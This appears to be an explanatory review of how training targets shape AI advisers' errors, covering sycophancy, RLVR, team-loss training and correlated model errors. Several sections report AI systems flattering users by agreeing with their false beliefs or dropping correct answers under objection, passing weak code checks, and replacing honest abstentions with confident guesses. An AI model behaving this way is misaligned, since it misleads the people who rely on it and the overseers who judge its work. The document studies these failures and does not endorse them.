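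With yes-or-no questions, adding raters can make the labels worse. If 60% of people make the same mistake on a question, the majority of three raters is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed that a model can exaggerate a small bias in its labels. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained the same kind of image-recognition network on two versions of the labels. The network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. The network trained on people's answers was 66% accurate and answered "sad" 65% of the time.

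Noise in the labels caused the exaggeration. If 53 of 100 people call an ambiguous set sad, a network that predicts the most likely label will label every such set sad. When Glickman and Sharot used random labels, 53% of them "sad", the network output "sad" every time. Its bias stayed at 3% when they used correct labels with 3% switched to "sad".

### Recorded outcomes

A model can be trained on a record of what happened instead of on human opinion. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but some patients report much more pain than their grade suggests. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others.

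*Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61% better than the traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain. The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the standard grades left out. A model trained to reproduce the grades would probably leave out many of the same signs, so it would confirm the omissions of a radiologist who consulted it.

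The network was not entirely independent of radiologists, because during training it also learned to predict 19 features of the kind they look for. Reported pain is also a good training target for estimating how much a knee hurts, but a poor one for estimating how damaged the joint is.

Recorded outcomes can also be biased. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites research by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that helped allocate health care. Its developers had trained it to predict patients' costs. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so even accurate cost records understated Black patients' needs. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, which put them at a disadvantage.

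### When people's decisions determine which outcomes exist

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict, among other things, whether the defendant will return to court. Recorded outcomes are also limited here, because only released defendants can return or fail to return. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on what defendants did after release instead of on judges' decisions. In one simulation, following the model's risk ranking reduced crime, which the study mainly measured as failure to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

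These are simulated results for a model that replaces judges' decisions, and the model predates today's language models. The results also depend on solving the selective labels problem, which arises because human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. In this case, nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but 50 have family in the courtroom, which the data do not show. Of those with family present, 10% would fail to return, compared with 40% of the others. If judges release only the 50 with family present, the model will learn that defendants with this record have a 10% risk of failing to return. If a court followed the model and released all 100, 25 would fail to return instead of the expected 10.

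The opposite error is harder to discover. If judges wrongly believe that some group is dangerous and never release anyone in it, no outcomes exist that could prove them wrong. A developer might fill the gap by assuming that everyone in jail would have reoffended, but then the model would repeat the judges' mistake. Assuming that every rejected job applicant would have done badly creates the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a more careful version, which uses experts' decisions as labels only where the experts consistently agree. This works where the experts are right, but a bias they share would be hardest to notice in the cases where they agree.

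Kleinberg and colleagues instead used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and that some judges are more lenient. *The Selective Labels Problem* develops the same idea into a general test. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers can have the model choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because all of the remaining 80 were released, their outcomes are known and can be compared with those of the strict judge's 80. The method makes the evaluation fair, but it can't supply outcomes for people even the most lenient judges jail.

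### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these checks to train models, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes it as the standard method for such tasks. RLVR works like RLHF, except that a program, rather than a model trained on human ratings, scores the responses. The program might compare a response with a known answer or run tests on the model's code.

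A mistake that raters share therefore can't earn the model a reward if the check is sound. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues that a correct check should distinguish good outcomes from bad, so any reward for a wrong answer is a fault in how the check was specified. Such faults can resemble human oversights. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of its code, and this automatic check had the same weakness as a hurried human rater.

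Checkable rewards can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that gains from RLVR can look too high partly because models replace abstentions with confident answers. It also reports that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared in fairer comparisons, though it still describes the method as effective. For someone using the model as an adviser, a confident guess is worse than an abstention, which would at least prompt them to look more closely.

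There is little direct evidence on whether RLVR reduces human-like biases in judgement. Reasoning models, which developers usually train partly on checkable answers, were insensitive to gain and loss framing in experiments by Ge and colleagues. Kraishan hypothesises that training models to give "rational" answers may explain why the models in his study reversed the human pattern of loss aversion, since a model that maximised the average payoff would choose that way. However, the same models still anchored as people do. Neither study compared the same model before and after RLVR, so other differences between the models could explain the results.

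### Answers computed from a theory

For some problems, a rule of probability determines the best answer, and developers can calculate it for as many training examples as they like. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied one such problem, in which an assistant recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which the user preferred, so a good assistant gradually works out what the user cares about.

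The researchers built a program that does this as well as possible. It starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the sets that fit the user's choice and lower the probability of the rest. The program chose the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%.

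Qiu and colleagues then trained three small open models in two ways. In "oracle" training, the models imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, they imitated the program's best guesses, many of which were wrong. The table gives average accuracy after the final round. The hotel and shopping tasks were new to the models. The shopping task used real products, for which the researchers could not easily calculate the best answer.

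| Task | Original models | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 59% | 73% |
| Hotels | 38% | 52% | 63% |
| Web shopping | 52% | 63% | 71% |

The correct answers were the worse target, probably because the evidence early in a conversation isn't enough to determine them. Suppose a user has picked a cheap flight with one stop over an expensive direct one. The user may want to save money, or may dislike some other feature of the direct flight. The oracle always recommends correctly in the next round, but a model couldn't have worked out how to do the same from the conversation. The program's guess does follow from the evidence, so a model can learn the reasoning behind it.

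A single recorded outcome doesn't show how likely the event was. If the event had a 70% chance of happening, the record contains only a 1 or a 0, while a theory that gives the right probability supplies 0.7. This randomness averages out over enough similar cases, unlike the shared bias in human labels. But with few cases or many possible situations, a model can learn more from calculated probabilities than from recorded outcomes.

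*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same trained models more closely, focusing on Google's Gemma 2. The version trained on the program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle version. The paper also estimated, from the models' internal activity, what each had inferred about the user. The oracle version had learned less accurate beliefs and made less use of the information it had. Giving it the other version's beliefs improved its recommendations, but not to the other version's level.

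Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on 500 human users. Models trained on the program's guesses again outperformed those trained on correct answers. They also outperformed the program itself, which was worse at handling people whose choices contradicted their stated preferences. The original models started well, because most people prefer cheaper flights, but did not improve with experience.

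In these tests, the models predicted what people would choose, and nobody used the models' advice to make a decision. Qiu and colleagues did not measure whether the training made the models' errors less like those of the people who had played the assistant. They left open whether the method would help larger models or models trained to reason in words.

### Human ratings and agreement with the user's mistakes

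Training on human ratings could create shared errors before a conversation, and also during it by teaching a model to agree with whatever the user already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses when this second effect happens. In its idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

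Suppose a user states a false belief and an untrained model would agree 30% of the time. Agreement rises to 54% if β*r* is 1 higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones, and falls to 14% if it is 1 lower. If the untrained model were almost sure of the truth and agreed only 1% of the time, the same 1-point advantage for agreeing would raise agreement to 2.7%. Training on ratings therefore does most harm where the model is uncertain and agreement earns the higher reward.

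To see how often the reward favours agreement, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. Publicly available reward models scored agreement higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

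Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. In the second case, training on their ratings would pass the shared bias directly to the AI. The paper conjectures that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, but does not test this.

Newer evidence suggests that most sycophancy does not begin in the preference stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage in three small open models. The table covers the two that went through RLVR after preference training. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user objects. The Perez test measures agreement with users' opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects users' self-image.

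| Test | Model | After instruction examples | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Across all three models, including SmolLM3, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On SycEval, the most relevant test here because its questions have correct answers, preference training made two of the three models less sycophantic. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and instruction examples.

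This doesn't rule out human opinion as a cause. People write some instruction examples, and models trained on human ratings write many others, so a tendency to agree could enter at that stage. Other AI models also produced much of the preference data for these three models, which makes the study a weak test of the effect of human ratings.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. The study tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models with only pretraining moved towards B, and more so if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user simply objected to an answer the model had already given, these models mostly kept it. Every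 version with later training gave way more often, including those whose only later training was on instruction examples. If the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

Yang and colleagues found that even models with only pretraining gave way to objections at high rates, which seems to conflict with this result. These models have not learned to hold a conversation, so the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers present the objection. Both studies found sycophancy before preference training.

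RLVR didn't remove sycophancy either. It was higher after RLVR than before in five of the six comparisons in the table, though mostly by very little. A likely explanation is that ordinary maths and programming exercises rarely include a user who insists on a wrong answer, so the model gets little practice in resisting one.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to provide that practice. If an expert's opinion quoted in the question is right in 80% of training examples, a model can earn rewards by following it. If the opinion is right only as often as chance, following it earns nothing extra, and the model has to work out the answer. In the paper's case studies, an untrained model often reasoned correctly and then deferred to the supposed expert. A model trained to imitate examples of independent reasoning learned their wording but not the reasoning. It wrote "I should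 not let popular opinion influence my judgment" and then gave a wrong answer without any analysis.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Many important questions have no correct answer to train on, which is an objection to all these targets. Whether a patient should have an operation depends partly on how they value a longer life against months of recovery. Kleinberg and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about bail, since judges may care about violent crime or racial inequality as well as the outcome a model predicts.

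Often, part of a question has a correct answer even when the rest depends on values. A hospital can record how many patients survive an operation, and a developer can train a model to predict survival while leaving the choice to the patient. Where the aim is to serve someone's preferences, as in the flight task, developers can use that person's own choices as the training target. They can also train for consistency without knowing the right answer, for example by rewarding a model for giving the same advice whether outcomes are presented as survival rates or death rates. However, separating facts from values can give too much influence to whatever is easiest to measure.

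The parts of a question that are purely matters of value have no normative answer that a person and a model could both get wrong. For those parts, human opinion may be the best available training target, though developers still have to decide whose opinion counts.

### Correct advice that looks wrong

A model without people's biases will disagree with them most where many of them make the same mistake, and they may conclude that the model is unreliable. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it.

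A model trained on correct answers can lose its advantage if people reject its advice. In the demand example, a forecaster who is 10 units too high on average and has typical noise of 20 units has a squared error of 500. If they give a weight of 0.5 to a model that exactly reproduces the human consensus, the bias remains but most of the noise disappears, and the squared error falls to 200. A model that is always right would reduce it to 125 at the same weight, but only to 245 at a weight of 0.3. The perfect model reduces error more than the consensus model only if the forecaster gives it a weight above 0.37. If the forecaster's noise were 5 units instead of 20, nearly all their error would be shared bias, and a weight of 0.08 would be enough.

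People can learn from accurate advice, at least on simple tasks. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. On each trial they gave an estimate, chose how much weight to put on an algorithm's answer, and then saw that answer. The average error of people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when the algorithm always gave the true percentage. Their estimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high when the algorithm was about 25 points too high on average. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally.

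The experiment with faces shows that this learning can undermine a judge-first design, which protects a person's first answer from the advice on that case but not from the advice on earlier ones. People saw the answers of the network trained on human labels only after giving their own, and they changed their answer in 33% of disagreements. By the last block of trials, they answered "sad" 61% of the time before seeing the network's answer, up from 50% at the start.

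Glickman and Sharot did not show anyone the network trained on correct answers, and they programmed the accurate algorithm in the dots experiment to report the truth instead of training it. None of these studies gave people two advisers that differed only in their training target. The benefit to joint decisions is therefore inferred from the models' accuracy, and the benefit depends on people giving the more accurate model enough weight.

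## Training a model to be right where people are wrong

A more accurate model helps people only where they use its answers. A team loss takes this into account by scoring the joint decision.

Let *m* be the model's answer to a case, *d* the final decision and *y* the correct answer, and let the penalty ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model is wrong with probability *e*ₘ, and the person working alone would be wrong with probability *e*ₕ. The person adopts the model's answer with probability *r*, whether or not it is right.

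| | Ordinary loss | Team loss |
|---|---|---|
| What training minimises | average of ℓ(*m*, *y*) | average of ℓ(*d*, *y*) |
| Expected penalty on one case | *e*ₘ | *r* × *e*ₘ + (1 − *r*) × *e*ₕ |

Training the model can't change *e*ₕ, so the team loss weights each of the model's mistakes by *r*. The weight ranges from zero for a mistake the person would overrule to full weight for one they would adopt.

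The weight therefore depends on whether people would take the advice, not on whether they are wrong. The two often go together, because people who are unsure tend to make more mistakes and take more advice. But someone who is sure of a wrong answer will ignore the model, so training gives no weight to correcting them.

### How a less accurate model can help more

Suppose a person is sure about 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 57 of them right. They are unsure about the other 40 and get 20 right. They keep their own answer when sure and use the model's when unsure.

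| Model | Right when the person is sure (of 60) | Right when the person is unsure (of 40) | Model alone | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary loss | 54 | 26 | 80 | 83 |
| Trained on team loss | 42 | 32 | 74 | 89 |

The team-trained model makes 26 mistakes, but 18 of them are on cases where the person ignores its advice. If errors are independent within each group of cases, the correlation between its errors and the person's is −0.06, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary model.

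This advantage disappears if people also take advice when they are sure. If the person adopted half of the model's answers on those 60 cases, the joint score would be 81.5 with either model.

### Early versions

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, studied systems that decide whether to consult a person, at a cost. They trained the model together with the rule for when to consult, whereas the usual approach is to train the model for accuracy and then add the rule. In one version, the training loss was computed on a weighted average of the person's answer, with weight *q*, and the model's, with weight 1 − *q*. When *q* was close to 1, the model's answer hardly affected the loss, so training concentrated on cases where *q* was lower.

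They tested this on sorting galaxies into five classes and on finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. For one family of systems, training the parts together cut the total loss on galaxies (errors plus a penalty for consulting a person) by an average of 39% with the simplest networks and 9% with larger ones. On the cancer task, the average cut was 4.5% with the simplest networks and at most 2% with larger ones. A small network can't be right everywhere, so where it is right matters more. This also matters more when some errors are worse than others. When missed cancers counted double, the gain for the largest networks on the cancer task rose from almost nothing to 1.7%.

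More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images. A model trained in the usual way was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model got all of it right. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more mistakes on images that pathologists almost never got wrong. This is the shift the method should produce, but only 127 images had pathologists' judgements, so the group contained about 13.

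Wilder and colleagues used recorded answers from people who had not seen the model's output. For the galaxies, the "correct" answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers, so any mistake that most volunteers shared would have counted as correct.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, applied the idea to advisers. In their analysis, a person either accepts the model's answer or solves the case alone, which costs effort λ. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. The person is rational, trusts the model's stated confidence and is right with the same probability *a* on every case, so they accept advice when the model's confidence is at least

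*a* − λ/(1 + β).

For a perfect solver who loses 0.5 in effort and 1 for a mistake, the threshold is 75%. Because *a* is the same in every case, this version of team loss can't direct the model to cases that people find hard. It can only make the model more accurate, and more often confident, where people will accept its advice.

Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Training on team loss raised the expected payoff in six of the eight combinations, but the payoff calculated from actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight. On the hospital data, for example, one classifier's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while its actual payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

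The expected payoff depends on the model's stated confidence, so a right answer given with 99% confidence scores higher than one given with 80%, although the person would accept both. On one of the credit datasets, the classifiers trained with the team loss became uncertain about every case. The person then had to solve them all, for a payoff of 0.5, compared with about 0.575 with the ordinary classifiers. Training with a team loss can therefore make joint decisions worse even when people behave exactly as modeled.

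### A test with participants

The best live evidence comes from Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. They assumed that people keep their own answer when their confidence is above some threshold and otherwise adopt the model's. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, someone with confidence *C* adopts the advice with probability 1 − *C*, so the best training weight for that case is also 1 − *C*.

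To estimate confidence, the researchers had 206 online workers classify 500 images without help and measured how often the workers agreed on each one. A second model then predicted confidence for the other training images. The images showed either everyday objects, such as parachutes, or breeds of dog. In the main experiment, 130 people each classified 18 images with advice from either a standard model or one trained with the confidence weights.

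| | Objects | Dogs | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (pilot study, different images) | 86% | 46% | 66% |
| Standard model alone | 86% | 61% | 73% |
| Confidence-weighted model alone | 63% | 71% | 67% |
| People with the standard model | 82% | 55% | 68% |
| People with the confidence-weighted model | 86% | 64% | 75% |

People did better with the less accurate model than with the more accurate one (p < 0.001), and its many mistakes on objects did not seem to mislead them. They also did better than the model alone or people alone, a result called complementarity. The published results do not include how often people and the model were wrong on the same image, so the fall in shared error is an inference from where accuracy rose.

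Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both models early because a fully trained model would have been so accurate that people would have had little to add. Their method, like Wilder and colleagues', helps most when a model can't be right on every case. In simulations, it also helped most when the standard model's strengths resembled the person's.

### Correcting people without losing their trust

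A model that is often wrong where people are sure may lose their trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, built this into the team loss. In their model, people always keep their own answer when sure. When unsure, they adopt the adviser's answer with probability

*r* = 1 − (share of the cases they are sure about on which the adviser contradicts them).

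In the earlier example, if errors are independent among the cases the person is sure about, the team-trained model agrees with the person on 68% of those cases. The person therefore adopts only 68% of its answers when unsure. The table adds an extreme specialist that guesses on every case the person is sure about.

| Adviser | Right when the person is sure (of 60) | Right when the person is unsure (of 40) | Joint score if trust is constant | Joint score if contradiction reduces trust |
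|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 54 | 26 | 83 | 82.2 |
| Team-trained model | 42 | 32 | 89 | 85.2 |
| Extreme specialist | 30 | 34 | 91 | 84.0 |
| Extreme specialist plus an agreeing model | 57 | 34 | 91 | 91 |

Past some point, making a single model better at correcting people reduces their trust by enough to outweigh the benefit. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove a version of this conflict for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. They propose training two models instead. One learns the correct answers, mainly on cases where people are unsure, and the other learns to reproduce people's own answers where they are sure. Since the system has no measure of how sure someone is, it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident.

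They tested this on the images of objects and dogs, where people alone are right about 65% of the time.

| Adviser | Adviser alone | Simulated joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both models, chosen by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

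The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% (6.0 percentage points) over the standard model and 6% (4.2 points) over the single model trained on team loss. For this comparison, the researchers simulated people's answers and confidence from the earlier pilot data instead of using live participants, and they assumed the rule for when people take advice. The simulation can't test whether contradiction reduces trust, because that effect is built into the rule.

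The live experiment casts some doubt on the rule. In the simulation, replacing the standard model with the correcting model raised joint accuracy by less than 1 point. When Mahmood and colleagues made a similar change with real people and the same set of images, accuracy rose by 7 points. If their participants adopted advice at random, the dog results imply that they adopted about 60% of the standard model's answers and 72% of the confidence-weighted model's, even though the confidence-weighted model was wrong much more often on objects. Each person saw only 18 images, so trust might still fall with longer use.

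The two-model system is more accurate on its own (82.6%) than the simulated joint decision (75.1%), so the simulated person would do better by always following it. It is also far more accurate than the standard model, whose training the researchers again stopped early. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a more accurate adviser, and the main results include no standard model of similar accuracy to rule this out.

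### Agreeing with people who are sure

A model that learns to reproduce confident answers also learns the confident mistakes. In the simulation this does no harm, because people who are sure never change their minds. In the example above, 3 of the 60 answers the person is sure about are wrong, and they stay wrong whichever adviser the person has.

Real people sometimes reconsider when someone disagrees with them, and a model that always agrees never prompts them to. Its agreement is no evidence that they are right, but it can still give them false confidence, as a copied diagnosis does. A doctor might then skip a further test.

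The harm is larger when people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the pilot data of Mahmood and colleagues, people were right on only 72% of the images where the second model predicted high confidence. A model that copied those answers perfectly would confirm people's mistakes on the other 28%. In part of their theory, Amin, Yin and Khanna assume that people's errors on such cases are scattered and unrelated to the model's. That assumption can't hold for a model that has learned to copy people's errors.

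Agreement does even more harm if the system chooses the wrong model. Simulated people scored 60.7% with the agreeing model alone, worse than with no advice. No one has tested whether the two-model system would reinforce confident errors in practice, but its design gives good reason to expect that it would.

Another way to avoid contradicting people is to give no advice. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) trained advisers on an expected team loss that includes the effort people spend resolving disagreements. The adviser withholds its answer when it expects the advice to do more harm than good. A person's confident mistake still goes uncorrected, but the adviser doesn't falsely confirm it.

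### Language models

Recent attempts to train language models for joint decisions mostly reward useful evidence or explanations rather than verdicts. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can tell if a person or an AI wrote a short text. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1, which pointed out features of the text without giving an answer. Volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, although the models were good at the task on their own.

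The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a text and hint. They then trained the open model Qwen 3.6 to write hints, with a reward of 1 + log *q*, where *q* is the simulator's predicted probability that a person will answer correctly. The reward is about 0.9 when *q* is 0.9 and about −1.3 when *q* is 0.1, so it heavily penalizes misleading hints.

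In a randomised experiment, real people making new decisions with these hints were 63.7% accurate, which was 8% to 12% better than with hints from models trained in other ways, including one rewarded for its own correct answers. This is direct evidence that training a language model on predicted human decisions can help people more than training it to be accurate. But the reward doesn't distinguish a hint that helps people judge the text from one that only reveals the model's opinion. If people learned to read the model's opinion from its hints, more of their remaining mistakes would come from the model.

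*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a small language model for finding evidence that an existing recommendation had missed. In a preregistered study, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They were right 60.9% of the time with this evidence, compared with 49.8% when they saw only the conversation and the recommendation. Direct predictions from a model trained on the same task didn't help (48.2%), though they contained the most useful information.

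The recommendation came from one demographic group of annotators, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of all annotators. The model therefore learned to correct one group where it disagreed with the majority, so the study can't show whether the method would correct a mistake that most people make.

*CollabLLM* (2025) also rewards a language model for its effect on simulated users, but with a different aim. In a study with 201 people, it raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Neither result shows that the model corrected their mistakes.

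### When people change or differ

All these methods need human judgements on the same kind of case, and most also need information about how people respond to advice. A developer can supplement a small sample by predicting people's answers to new cases, as Mahmood and colleagues did, but errors in those predictions then affect where the model learns to be accurate.

People's judgements may also change once they see the model's advice. Training with a team loss fitted to unaided answers lets the model make mistakes where people are reliable, on the assumption that they will stay reliable. In the data of Shi and colleagues, people judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe robot plans correctly without help, 81.2% after seeing Sonnet's candidate answers and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. The comparison is observational, but advice from a model trained to leave such plans to people might weaken the skill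 that the training relies on. Guo, Hartline and colleagues suggest updating the estimates periodically but have not tested this.

A model that advises one person well can advise another badly. Suppose a second person is sure about the 40 cases that the first found hard, and gets 38 right, but is unsure about the other 60. If trust is constant, the joint score is 92 with the ordinary model and 80 with the team-trained one. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore fit each adviser to one expert's accuracy, confidence and willingness to accept advice. In tests that combined real data with simulated behaviour, these personal advisers added more value than the alternatives. Fitting them requires a record of each expert's decisions and responses to advice, which a hospital would not have for a newly hired doctor.

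## Mixing dissimilar models

An organisation can consult several existing models instead of training an adviser for each expert. The models can correct one another if they make different mistakes.

Suppose *k* models each estimate next month's demand for a product. None is biased, each has an average squared error of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates has an expected squared error of

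ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*k*.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. The table gives the result as a multiple of one model's squared error.

| Correlation between models | 1 model | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.6, three models achieve two-thirds of the possible reduction. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would do worse than two independent models, which would score 0.50.

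Models can also differ from one another and still share people's mistakes. Suppose each model's squared error of 100 has three parts: 30 from mistakes that models and people share, 30 from mistakes that only models share, and 40 from mistakes unique to that model. Any two models then have an error correlation of 0.6. If a forecaster's squared error is also 100, and 30 of it comes from the mistakes shared with the models, the forecaster's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each model's.

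Averaging ten of these models cuts their squared error to 64 but leaves the 30 they share with the forecaster. The correlation with the forecaster rises to 0.375 because averaging mostly removes mistakes the forecaster didn't share. If the forecaster weights their own estimate and the models' average equally, the squared error is 56, compared with 65 when using one model. A single model that shared none of the forecaster's mistakes would bring it down to 50. Averaging any number of the other models could not get it that low, whatever weights the forecaster used.

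Developers therefore need to measure correlation between models separately from correlation between models and people. In Shi and colleagues' data, phi was 0.60 between the two models but only 0.41 between people and each model.

### How alike language models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They estimated how this rate varied with the models' characteristics.

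| | Hugging Face (349 models) | Helm (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, actual average | 42% | 60% |
| Change if both models have the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

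On Hugging Face, models of similar size also agreed more. Using models from different developers therefore helps a little, but two accurate models are likely to share wrong answers whoever made them. Models sold under different brands may even be the same model. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

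More accurate models may share more errors because of the questions they miss, rather than because they reason more alike. They fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option, so they are more likely to choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, they will also agree on the right answer, which is then scored as a shared error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

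similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, or about 65.3% in total. If they agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Unlike phi, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

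Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, there would probably have been no such questions, even if each model had been wrong 70% of the time. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%.

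Spiro suggests three reasons why models from different companies make similar errors: they learn from much of the same text, their developers train them on human ratings in similar ways, and nearly all use the transformer architecture. Goel and colleagues' analysis somewhat supports the second reason, since the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. It supports the third less, because models with another architecture, Mamba, did not seem different enough to solve the problem.

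Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. The phi of 0.60 comes from much newer models, but no one has applied the same measure to both generations, so we can't tell from it whether the trend has continued.

### Asking one model many times

An easier way to get several opinions is to sample one model repeatedly or give it several personas, such as an optimist and a sceptic. Repeated sampling averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the mistakes it makes every time. If 90% of its squared error comes from these mistakes, its samples have an error correlation of 0.9. Averaging ten samples would then reduce the squared error by only 9%, while averaging three different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would reduce it by 27%.

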